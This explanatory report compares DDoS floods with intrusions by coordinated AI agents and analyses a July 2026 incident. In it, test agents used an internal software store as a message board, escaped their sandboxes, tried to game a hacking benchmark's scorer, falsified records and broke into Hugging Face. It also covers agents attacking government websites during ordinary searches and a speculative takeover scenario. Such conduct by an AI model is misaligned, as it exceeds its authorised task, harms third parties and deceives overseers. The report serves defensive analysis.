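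The floods did not grow in proportion to the botnet either. The strongest network-layer attack Qrator saw in the third quarter of 2025 reached 1.15 terabits a second, compared with the 2024 record of 1.14.

AI may still have helped. To show that it did, Qrator would need evidence from the botnet itself, such as malware with clear signs that AI wrote it, or records of an agent testing devices and switching methods when one failed. Qrator could also compare how long attackers took to exploit newly published flaws before and after they had AI tools. ITPro reports no evidence of this kind, so Leskin's explanation is a guess.

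### Which groups are easiest to stop?

A group of agents that one developer runs on computers it controls should be the easiest to stop, if the developer notices and wants to stop them. The developer can end the test, shut down the computers or block their internet access without having to find a hidden operator. On the wiki, the moderator's deletions only led the agents to make backups. The activity then fell to zero about a day after OpenAI's first visits, which the researchers take as a sign that the company shut the agents down.

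But it took four weeks from the first posts to get that far. Stopping one group also did not prevent the next. In July, OpenAI agents used another unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face, according to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate it. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the public about the wiki until journalists did. The moderator therefore had no easy way to learn whom to ask for help.

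A botnet is harder to stop because its operator hides and does not want to cooperate. Still, arresting one person or seizing one server can sometimes stop many machines from attacking. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged a 22-year-old in Oregon with running a botnet that had carried out more than 370,000 attacks. But the devices usually stay vulnerable, so someone else can take them over. As the original Mirai botnet shrank in October 2016, botnets built from its published code grew.

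Agents used by many unrelated people on one model are the hardest to stop by targeting a leader, because no one directs the whole group. If 3,000 people's agents all visit the same small website, each person has made a reasonable request, and stopping any one of them barely reduces the traffic. The company that runs the model could cut off all of them, but it would also cut off everyone using the model for something else.

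If the agents all depend on that company's servers, the company could take a milder step and change the model or the software around it so that agents spread their requests over several sites or wait before trying again. Netgear had to hope that the owners of 700,000 routers would install its corrected software, whereas an AI company can update a hosted model for every user at once. It cannot do this for an open-weight model, which users can download and run on their own computers. Once thousands of people have copies, a flaw in the model's behavior is about as hard to remove as the fault in Netgear's routers.

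## Why intrusion by AI agents does not behave like a flood

When a developer shuts down agents that are flooding a website, the site usually recovers within minutes. But if the agents have broken into the site, shutting them down does not retrieve the files they copied, and any passwords they stole still work. A flood needs a large volume of requests, while an intrusion needs only one success and may involve very little traffic. The intrusion can last until someone finds it and repairs the damage.

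The number of agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face mattered in a different way from the number of machines in a botnet. Hundreds of agents took part, which makes the attack easy to mistake for something like a DDoS attack.

### One success is enough

Suppose that every attempt to break into a system has the same probability p of succeeding, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

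1 − (1 − p)^N

The table shows the result when p is 0.001, or one chance in a thousand. This value is illustrative; the real one depends on the target and the attacker's skill.

| Attempts that reach the target | Probability of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.7% |
| 70 | 7% |
| 700 | 50% |
| 7,000 | 99.9% |

A defender who blocks 90 per cent of 700 attempts lowers the probability of a break-in from 50 to 7 per cent. The risk falls roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, but 7 per cent is still far too high for a bank or a hospital. Against 7,000 attempts, blocking the same share only lowers the probability from 99.9 to 50 per cent.

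In the earlier example of a server flooded by 5,000 agents, the first 2,500 did no noticeable harm, so removing 90 per cent of the requests was enough. Break-in attempts have no such harmless range, because the first attempt is as likely to succeed as the 700th.

Intrusion attempts also add up over time. A server that has answered yesterday's requests starts today with an empty queue, but 70 intrusion attempts a day for ten days have the same chance of getting an intruder in as 700 in one day. Limiting the rate of requests therefore gives a defender more time to notice an intruder, but it lowers the eventual risk only if the defender uses that time.

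Lowering p works as well as lowering N. If the defender fixes enough flaws to bring p down to 0.0001, 700 attempts again have a 7 per cent chance of success. If the defender fixes every flaw the agents could use, the number of agents no longer matters. Floods have no equivalent fix, because a service has to accept requests to be useful.

### When agents share what they find

Attempts by real groups of agents are not independent, because copies of one model tend to try the same things. If all 700 agents try the same approach, they all succeed or all fail, and the probability of a break-in is 0.1 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for 700 independent attempts.

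Sharing discoveries has the opposite effect. Many break-ins take several steps, such as finding a password, getting a server to run a command and then gaining administrator privileges. Suppose there are three steps and each agent has a one in a hundred chance of completing each. An agent working alone has a one in a million chance of completing all three, so the chance that any of 700 isolated agents gets in is 0.07 per cent. If the agents tell each other what works, each step has to succeed only once in the whole group, and the chance of completing all three rises to 99.7 per cent.

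Blocking 90 per cent of these cooperating agents would lower the chance to 13 per cent. Leaving all 700 running but cutting off their communication would lower it to 0.07 per cent. A flood, by contrast, affects the server the same way whether or not the senders talk to each other, as long as they send the same requests.

The example favors the agents by assuming that each one tries every step and that they understand and trust each other's messages. But it shows why the number of agents alone is a poor measure of the danger.

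### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise gives an agent a program with a flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to obtain secret text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do at their best.

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. According to their account, about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5 per cent on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

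OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. Many of them had an impossible task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises, the intended flaw cannot be used to obtain the flag. Agents that had run out of legitimate ideas started looking for ways to cheat.

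All the sandboxes installed software from the same internal store, called Artifactory. On the evening of 8 July, an agent noticed that it could create folders there and that other agents could see them. It created a folder whose name was a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

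It took the agents less than four hours to find a way to calculate the correct flag for any exercise, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents spent the next days trying to deceive or tamper with a scorer they had misunderstood.

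Most of them apparently attacked Hugging Face for the same reason. The platform stores records of AI models attempting similar exercises, and the agents hoped to use these records to learn how the scorer worked. METR considers this a more important motive than stealing answers, which is plausible because the agents could already calculate the answers. Some agents had other motives, such as finding a proper solution to their own exercise or getting passwords and computers for the group.

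The attack developed in stages:

- **10 July.** An agent that called itself 38148c found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. It posted them on the message board.
- **11 July, about 04:40 UTC.** The same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose some of its own files. A second agent repeated the trick and posted instructions, and hundreds of agents dropped what they were doing to join in.
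- **11 July, about 16:00.** Another agent got a Hugging Face server to run its commands. The agents then began moving from that server to others.
- **12 July, about 01:30.** A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs.
- **13 July.** Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still active.

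About 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's server clusters in less than 13 hours. They ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

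Most of the harm was therefore to confidentiality. An agent also changed code in a private repository and proposed it for use, but the change never reached the running service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and it mentions no outage.

The agents did all this with very little activity. According to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which quotes the company's reconstruction, the agents were inside for about two and a half days. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions from 9 to 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. An action can involve more than one request, but even a hundred requests per action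 would average about nine a second that day, fewer than iFixit received from a single crawler in 2024.

### How the two companies found out

Victims notice a flood because the service slows down or stops, but an intruder can avoid disturbing anything, so the victim has to look for signs. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and the combination of several alerts revealed the break-in. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

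The first models Hugging Face tried for this analysis refused to help, because the work involved submitting real attack commands and the commercial services' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. When the company announced the intrusion on 16 July, it still did not know whose agents had attacked it.

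OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI reported unusual activity in its research systems, and investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

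Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the people on call decided the test could continue.

An overload finally led OpenAI to pause some tests. On 4 July the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working, and investigators of the outage discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the system more than a week before. The flood was unintended, much like those that crawlers cause, and it exposed an intrusion that might otherwise have gone on longer. A group of agents that put less load on the system would not have exposed itself this way.

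Ending the overload did not solve the problem. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the old message board. OpenAI also blocked the flaw that the agents had used, then restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next evening, agents had found other ways to leave messages and reach the internet.

The intrusion also outlasted the agents that carried it out. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. They used the keys to create new administrator credentials, then took control of a cluster of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disable 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and rebuild the cluster. Hugging Face also had to rebuild servers and replace its credentials. In 2000, by contrast, Yahoo was back online after about three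 hours and had no stolen keys to replace.

Even finding out what had happened was expensive. In six days, METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI credits, which OpenAI provided, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read.

### What the other agents added

The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that sharing discoveries matters more than the number of separate attempts. One agent found the credentials and the first weakness in Hugging Face's servers. Another was the first to run commands on the servers. Most of the 700 agents used what these two had found, so their attempts were not separate and N = 700 would be the wrong value to use in the formula.

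Posting a discovery quickly drew other agents into the attack. When an agent confirmed that Hugging Face's servers would disclose files, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were involved. Within hours, more than 90 per cent were. Agents that arrived later could start from the working method without repeating the search.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for others. To find out how the scorer worked, some set up programs that would send information to the board after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped running. Others tried to crash the program they were supposed to hack, to see whether a modified version would replace it. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. An isolated agent would have had no reason to run such an experiment, since it could not have used the result.

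METR believes that the group of agents reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But it also finds it difficult to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. They got in each other's way, overwrote each other's files and impersonated each other by accident. By the time most of them stopped, they still had no general way to deceive the scorer.

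A fair test would give the same exercises to ten, a hundred and a thousand agents, with and without a message board, and count how often they reached each stage. Nobody has published such a test, so it remains possible that 50 cooperating agents would have got into Hugging Face almost as quickly as 700, or that 38148c would have done most of the work of breaking in alone with more time.

The message board had no official leader, but some agents directed others. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. It focused mainly on the scorer, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. The eleven most important leaders had all stopped by early on 12 July, and the attack soon faded. But so many ordinary agents stopped at the same time that nobody can tell whether losing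 the leaders alone would have been enough, as it can be with a botnet.

Agents could also refuse. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, and 38148c itself vetoed a plan to deceive people at Hugging Face. Most of the others joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

The counts of agents and messages are reliable because they come from stored records and cover well over 95 per cent of the activity on the main board. The account of motives is less certain. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong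 objected to this, and to the narrow period and list of questions that OpenAI had agreed to. One argued that nobody should call the result independent. METR states that it disclosed in the report any removal that was important to its conclusions.

### Break-in attempts during ordinary searches

The agents at Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, so their hacking is not very surprising. Researchers from the AI research lab Transluce, the security company Corridor and other organisations have also found agents that tried to break into websites while looking up statistics.

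*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that combines high volume with an attempted intrusion. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website with data on schools, using Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on demand. One request contained a simple injection, text meant to trick a database into ignoring its normal filters, but the injection failed.

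The agents seem to have been answering a question from a Google benchmark about which of four states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of race-related bullying. The department said it saw no effect on its services. If the agents spread their requests over the whole day, they sent two to three a second, which a government website should be able to handle.

The 200,000 requests and the injection posed separate risks. If the department had blocked 90 per cent of the requests at random, the load would have fallen by 90 per cent, but the injection would still have had a 10 per cent chance of getting through. Its success would then have depended only on how the website handled it. Unlike a request in a flood, the injection was recognisable by itself, so a filter that checks each request for such text could have stopped it without limiting anyone's traffic. The same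 filter would not have stopped an agent that logged in to Hugging Face with a real user's credentials.

Arquivo.pt recorded only 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, the national archive, on 28 May and 9 June, apparently from agents looking for records of divorces between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen of them, about one in 70, carried attack payloads, meaning text designed to exploit a flaw. All 13 seem to have failed. The Department of Education had one known attempt in more than 200,000 requests. The number of requests is therefore a very poor guide to the number of attacks among them.

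A week earlier, the same group had published Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. Agents had been using urlquery.net, a service that checks web addresses for security problems, to reach pages they couldn't otherwise access. In May and June they tried to break into three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Each time, they first tried to get the data by normal means. Cable and colleagues saw only a few attempts and no sign that any of them worked, but warned that their records were incomplete.

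That warning proved justified in Australia. On the day they published, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, probably including the one in their data. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an agent gained unauthorised access to non-public government information. *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (YAC News, 2026) adds that the agent wrote files to an internal government server and that Australia has begun a forensic investigation. YAC News is a minor outlet, so this report is less certain than the access itself. Its headline also overstates what happened, since Cable and colleagues found no access to non-public information in the American and Canadian cases.

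How confidently one can blame OpenAI's agents differs from case to case.

| Target | Known result | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Administrator-level access, private code and data copied | Certain: OpenAI confirmed it |
| Australian government | Non-public information reached | Certain: OpenAI acknowledged its involvement |
| Data USA | No sign of success | Strong: same targets, methods and timing as the agents on the German wiki |
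| US Department of Education | One failed injection, no effect on service | Likely: a label beginning with "oai" on more than 10,000 requests |
| Library and Archives Canada | 13 attempts, apparently all failed | Possible: similar methods, but the researchers do not attribute it with confidence |
| University of New Mexico | No sign of success | Possible: the researchers found no direct link |

The "oai" label, like the account names on the German wiki, would be weak evidence alone. But OpenAI has disclosed that its agents interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to *OpenAI reveals how its AI agents went rogue on US government websites* (The News International, 2026). OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems.

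Other companies' agents have also misbehaved in tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, reported 19 instances of unsanctioned behaviour in 122 attempts during a cybersecurity test, or about one for every six attempts. This rate can't be used as p in the formula, because an agent that oversteps its instructions has not necessarily broken into anything. The probability of an intrusion depends on how often agents try to break in, which is mainly under the AI developer's influence, and on how often those attempts succeed, which is mainly under the website owner's.

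### Old techniques, or more than halfway to a takeover?

Jack Cable, co-founder of Corridor and one of the researchers who found the attempts on government websites, called them "quite limited, quite rudimentary" in an interview for *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026). He thinks AI models mostly exploit kinds of flaws that defenders have known about for decades and know how to prevent. If he is right, the usual security advice still applies, which is to fix known flaws, replace leaked passwords and limit what each account can do. These measures all lower p, and they work against any number of agents.

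Cable still found it "quite concerning" that agents with ordinary tasks were trying such things at all. A technique that works on one website in a thousand is of little use to a person who has to try each site by hand, but an agent can keep trying with very little effort. Michael Morgenstern, a consultant Sabin also interviewed, similarly said that one person with AI can now run old attacks at scale.

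"Rudimentary" also describes the government cases much better than the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI lists at least three flaws in Artifactory that nobody knew about before its agents exploited them. The flaws may belong to familiar types, as Cable says, but a company cannot install a fix for a flaw that its supplier has not discovered. It can still limit the damage by separating its systems, so that a break-in to one does not give access to the others.

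Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was far more alarmed by the Hugging Face attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) compares it with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it would pass. She writes that, by comparison, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This was her personal opinion, not METR's.

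Cotra's argument is more about the agents' cooperation and aims than their hacking skills. More than a thousand agents worked on projects that continued after individual agents had stopped. They took risks for each other and tried to falsify the records of their actions. Cotra thinks another change of this size could lead agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. She expected them to be capable of this within about six months, by early 2027. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect them and gradually gain control of the company's work. If governments and armies had come to depend on that company's AI by then, the agents might be able to seize power. She did not predict that this last step would happen within six months, although some readers understood her that way.

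There is evidence for part of this. Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems more than once, and the company took weeks to understand what was happening. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. These were small and obvious tests, but METR cannot rule out that it missed subtler ones.

The weak part of the argument is the step from cheating on a test to wanting lasting control. The agents in METR's transcripts wanted a good score. In the cases METR saw, when agents reasoned about altering records, they were thinking about how to deceive the automated scorer, not people. Several agents also willingly ended their own runs, which is odd for an agent that wants to stay in power. Cotra acknowledges that the agents were not trying very hard to be secretive, but replies that they easily could have been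 if they had wanted to deceive people. That is a good reason to worry about future agents, but it doesn't show that these ones were halfway there. "50 per cent of the way" also has no clear meaning without a list of the steps and some idea of how hard each one is.

Cable and Cotra disagree less than they seem to, because Cable was judging the agents' techniques and Cotra was judging how they cooperated. Cotra's scenario could happen even if the agents use simple techniques, because a group that shares its results can combine many small successes. It would become much less likely if developers stopped agents from communicating without permission and removed what earlier agents had left behind.

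Her view would have stronger support if agents kept their access after their task was over or hid from OpenAI's staff. The closest case so far was on 19 July, when agents used keys that other agents had left in Artifactory. But any agent could read those keys without a password, so they were probably left over from an earlier attempt to cheat rather than stored for later agents to use.

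## Absorbing and filtering traffic at the target

Over thirty years, network engineers have learned to keep a service running during a flood of traffic without first stopping the senders. They add capacity at the target or discard requests that seem harmful. Extra capacity works the same way whoever sends the requests, but filtering gets much harder when some of the machines sending them are working for real customers.

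### SYN cookies and limits per address

Before the SYN flood against Panix in 1996, experts generally thought such attacks had no solution, because an attacker can fill a waiting list of any length. Ten days after the attack began, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein proposed doing without the list. He worked out the details with Eric Schenk, and Bernstein, in *SYN cookies*, gives his own account of the method. In outline, it works like this:

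1. A client asks for a connection. Normally the server makes a note of the request and replies with a starting number, which it can choose fairly freely.
2. With SYN cookies, the server makes no note. It calculates the number from the client's address, the time and a secret key.
3. A genuine client confirms the connection by sending back the number plus one.
4. The server repeats the calculation. If the result matches, it opens the connection as if it had remembered the request.

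An attacker who gives a false return address never sees the SYN cookie, the number the server sends back, and would need millions of guesses to hit a valid one. But the number is too short to hold every detail of the request, so these connections lose some features that speed up large transfers. Eddy notes that systems therefore typically switched SYN cookies on only under strain.

Simpler remedies, such as dropping half-open connections sooner, were less effective. In the earlier example, 20 packets a second kept a server full because it held each half-open connection for 50 seconds. If the server drops them after 10 seconds, the attacker needs 100 packets a second, which is still only 4 kilobytes a second, and some customers with slow connections can no longer connect. *New Denial of Service Attack on Panix* (Bass, 1996) quotes another proposal from the same week, which was to put a separate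 machine in front of the network to hold each request until the caller confirmed it. Companies that sell DDoS protection now do something similar on a much larger scale.

Attackers adapted by using botnets, whose machines have real addresses and can complete a connection. SYN cookies do not stop botnets or AI agents, since an agent also has to complete a connection to read a page.

For completed connections, the server can use a rate limit, which counts the requests from each address and refuses any above a set number, say 60 a minute. This works against a single machine sending thousands of requests, but not when the requests are spread across many machines. The 5,000 agents that overloaded a server in the earlier example each sent only one request every 100 seconds. A person who opened two pages would exceed any limit low enough to stop them. The crawlers that troubled SourceHut and git.kernel.org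 also spread their requests across many addresses.

A low limit also blocks legitimate users who share an address. If 200 employees use the internet through one office address and each opens a page a minute, a limit of 60 requests a minute refuses 70 per cent of their requests. AI agents can have the same problem, because an AI company may run thousands of customers' agents from a few addresses in a data centre. A rate limit may therefore block legitimate agents while missing a botnet spread across people's homes.

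### Scrubbing centres and anycast

SYN cookies and rate limits do not help when the link to the server is full, because packets are lost before they reach the server. In the early 2000s, companies began selling a remedy called scrubbing. During an attack, the scrubbing company routes the customer's traffic through a data centre with far more capacity than the customer has. The data centre discards the attack traffic and sends the rest on to the customer.

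Many customers used scrubbing only on demand, because routing traffic through the scrubbing service costs money and slows the traffic down. Switching it on took time, since someone had to notice the attack and order the change of route, and routers elsewhere on the internet had to learn the new route. An attacker can exploit this delay by sending short bursts that end before the traffic is rerouted. Customers can avoid the delay by routing their traffic through the service permanently.

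Anycast doesn't require a detour. An internet address normally belongs to one place, but with anycast, many sites announce the same address and routers send each packet to the site they calculate is nearest, so a flood from all over the world is split among the sites. Cloudflare has 500 terabits a second of capacity across more than 330 cities, an average of about 1.5 terabits a second per city. If the record flood of 31.4 terabits a second spread evenly, each city would receive about 95 gigabits a second.

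But botnets are spread unevenly. If a quarter of that flood came from devices near three cities, each city would receive 2.6 terabits a second, well above the average capacity. A flood can also fill local internet providers' links before it reaches the protected sites, as Aisuru's traffic did in the United States.

Content delivery networks (CDNs) store copies of popular pages at many sites and answer most requests without contacting the customer's own server. A million requests for a home page may therefore put almost no load on that server.

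Attackers respond with "cache busting", adding random text to each web address so that the CDN has no stored copy and must request the page from the customer's server. They also attack login pages, which need a fresh response for every visitor. AI crawlers can unintentionally have the same effect when they request obscure pages. An attacker who discovers the server's own address can bypass the CDN, unless the server accepts traffic only from the CDN.

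### Why people are too slow

Most DDoS attacks end in under ten minutes, and the record flood lasted 35 seconds, so an engineer who needs five minutes to read an alert and ten more to choose a filter will usually be too late. There are also too many attacks to handle by hand. Cloudflare stopped about 8,200 network-layer attacks an hour in the third quarter of 2026. If each had taken ten minutes of an engineer's time, the company would have needed nearly 1,400 engineers on duty at all times.

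Yoachimik and Pacheco argue that such attacks are too fast for any person or on-demand service to respond to. They work for Cloudflare, which competes with sellers of on-demand scrubbing, but they are right about short attacks. People still have time to help during long attacks, such as one in the third quarter of 2026 that came from a descendant of the Mirai botnet and lasted 49.7 hours.

Attackers have also learned to vary their traffic. One fixed rule could catch all the traffic from the *Phrack* attack code, but that no longer works. In a 2025 flood of 29.7 terabits a second, attackers randomly changed various features of the packets and hit an average of 15,000 ports (numbered entry points on a machine) each second. Cloudflare's software had to find a pattern and start blocking without a person checking its choice.

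### What a filter gets wrong

A filter that is right 99 per cent of the time can still block as many legitimate requests as abusive ones. If a website receives a million requests, of which 1 per cent are abusive, and its filter classifies 99 per cent of each kind correctly, the filter will block 9,900 abusive requests and 9,900 legitimate ones.

| | Abusive | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
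| Blocked | 9,900 | 9,900 | 19,800 |
| Let through | 100 | 980,100 | 980,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter wrongly blocks only 1 per cent of legitimate requests, but these outnumber abusive requests 99 to 1, so half of the requests it blocks are legitimate. To reduce that share to 1 per cent, it could wrongly block only about one in 10,000 legitimate requests.

The same filter does very well during a heavy flood. If 99 per cent of the million requests are abusive, it blocks 980,100 abusive requests and only 100 legitimate ones. This is a good reason to use strict filters only during an attack. That approach is harder to apply to mild, permanent overload, such as the traffic from AI crawlers, because a site would have to filter strictly every day.

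Legitimate visitors are affected more than the 1 per cent error rate suggests. If errors were random, a customer who needs 20 requests to buy something would have an 18 per cent chance of being blocked at least once. In practice, errors repeatedly affect the same people, such as those with unusual browsers. Many sites therefore test suspicious visitors instead of blocking them immediately. Cloudflare alone serves 7.6 billion of these tests a day.

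### When a real customer sends an agent

Bot filters have mostly relied on signs that software rather than a person is sending the requests. In the third quarter of 2025, according to Yoachimik and Pacheco, nearly 70 per cent of the HTTP attacks on Cloudflare's customers came from botnets the company already knew. About another 20 per cent came from fake or "headless" browsers, or had other suspicious technical features. So Cloudflare could recognize roughly nine attacks in ten by who sent the requests or what software they used, without having to judge what the requests were for.

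Even with a perfect test for automation, a site could no longer decide which requests to refuse, because legitimate customers may also use AI agents. An agent on a server may well use a headless browser, which runs without a screen, to book a train ticket for a paying customer. Helpful agents also work faster than people, so speed is a poor way to identify malicious requests.

The content of the requests may not distinguish harmful traffic from legitimate traffic either. For example, two agents might each check the price of 200 flights to Lisbon, one for a user who wants a cheap holiday and the other for a user who is copying the prices for a rival airline. The requests can be identical, and the airline learns the difference only when one of the users buys a ticket.

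The remaining signals for filtering are mostly an account's history, the processor time its requests use, and any proof of identity the agent can offer, such as a digital signature. A site could give each account ten seconds of processor time an hour. At a tenth of a second per search, that allows 100 searches, whether a person or an agent makes them, and the site doesn't have to guess anyone's motives. But the limit works only if accounts are hard to get, unlike those of the bug reporters curl banned. It also doesn't help when 3,000 honest customers send their agents in the same minute. The site then has no abuse to filter out and needs more capacity or a queue.

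### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Few organisations can afford hundreds of data centres around the world, so many rely on the same few providers for protection. Cloudflare protects more than 20 per cent of the web. On 18 November 2025, a fault in its bot detection took down much of its network for about three hours (Cloudflare, 2025).

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to be automated. The model needs a file that lists its input features. Because attackers change their methods quickly, Cloudflare sends a new version of this file to its whole network every few minutes.

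At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on a database. The query that builds the file then began to return duplicate entries, and the file grew from its normal size of about 60 features to more than 200. The software that directs customers' traffic could accept at most 200, so it crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

Cloudflare's engineers first suspected a very large DDoS attack, and staff worried in an internal chat that the Aisuru botnet was responsible. The network kept recovering and failing again because only part of the database had the new permissions, so some versions of the file were good and others bad. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down at the same time by coincidence. Staff stopped the bad file at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing by 14:30, though some services took until 17:06 to recover.

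The account comes from the company at fault, but it includes the faulty code and several embarrassing details. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company, also saw from outside that the errors came from servers rather than broken network connections.

Some customers were on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Those who had told Cloudflare to block bots therefore blocked large numbers of people. Most customers could not log in to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare test for human visitors that had also failed. Once the test worked again, the backlog of logins and repeated attempts overloaded the control panel until about 15:30, in a small retry storm like the one Netgear's routers caused.

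A three-hour outage is only 0.03 per cent of a year, and a small website without protection could easily lose more time than that to attackers, so Cloudflare is probably still worth using for most individual sites. The danger is that so many sites fail together. A customer who cannot reach one shop may find its competitors down too. ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

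Customers may also bypass their provider to get back online, which leaves them without its protection. After the outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies to ask themselves, including which emergency routing changes they had made and whether these had become permanent.

The outage shows a risk of automatic defence. Cloudflare distributes the file quickly because a slow update would give attackers time, but this also meant that a bad file spread everywhere before anyone noticed the mistake. Trying each version on a few machines first would probably have caught it, but would also slow the response to new bots. Cloudflare said it would check its own files as strictly as it checks customers' input and add more switches for turning features off across the network.

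### What extra capacity can do

Spare capacity helps against AI agents when the overloaded resource is a machine. For the server that failed under 5,000 agents' requests, doubling the capacity would cut the mean time per request to 1/(200 − 100), or 0.01 seconds, which is faster than before the agents came. The owner can do this without knowing which requests came from agents, but has to pay for the second server, which is a burden for a volunteer project.

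Courts and moderators can't add capacity this way, because a new judge takes years to train. They also can't pool it as easily. Cloudflare can promise the same spare capacity to millions of customers because attackers don't hit them all at once. But chatbots became available to claimants at every social court at about the same time, so when one court is busy, its neighbours may be too. An office can publish a reply to a common question, much as a CDN stores a popular page, but each benefit claim needs its own decision.

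Extra capacity does not stop an intrusion. Hugging Face's servers had enough processing power when agents broke into them in July 2026, and faster servers would have responded to the agents more quickly without keeping them out.

### How fast defenders react to agents

Someone who supports the DDoS comparison could reply that the useful lesson is automation, not capacity. If software can recognise and block a flood in seconds, perhaps it can do the same to an intruder. The evidence from 2026 supports this much more for detecting intruders than for responding to them.

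Intruders using AI can move fast. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation in which the intruder used an AI agent. The security company CrowdStrike investigated it. When a security control blocked the agent's first attempt, the agent changed tactics after 29 seconds. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the network's accounts. CrowdStrike used to recommend detecting an intruder within one minute, investigating within ten and repairing the damage within 60. A CrowdStrike executive now calls that rule "kind of dead". In this attack, a team that took the full hour would have been too late to prevent the theft.

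Other attacks take hours. In some intrusions with ARTEX, a freely available system of hacking agents, attackers gained privileged access in under three hours, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a case, investigated by Palo Alto Networks' research team, in which AI agents helped an attacker breach a company's network in just under ten hours. Companies that sell security products, such as Palo Alto Networks, have a reason to publicise their fastest cases.

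There are fewer figures for defenders. The most useful come from the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer organisation that reports security flaws to the people who can fix them. In September 2026, attackers used AI agents and two previously unknown flaws to break into its helpdesk system. Columbus reports that DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount its first response and nine more hours to contain it.

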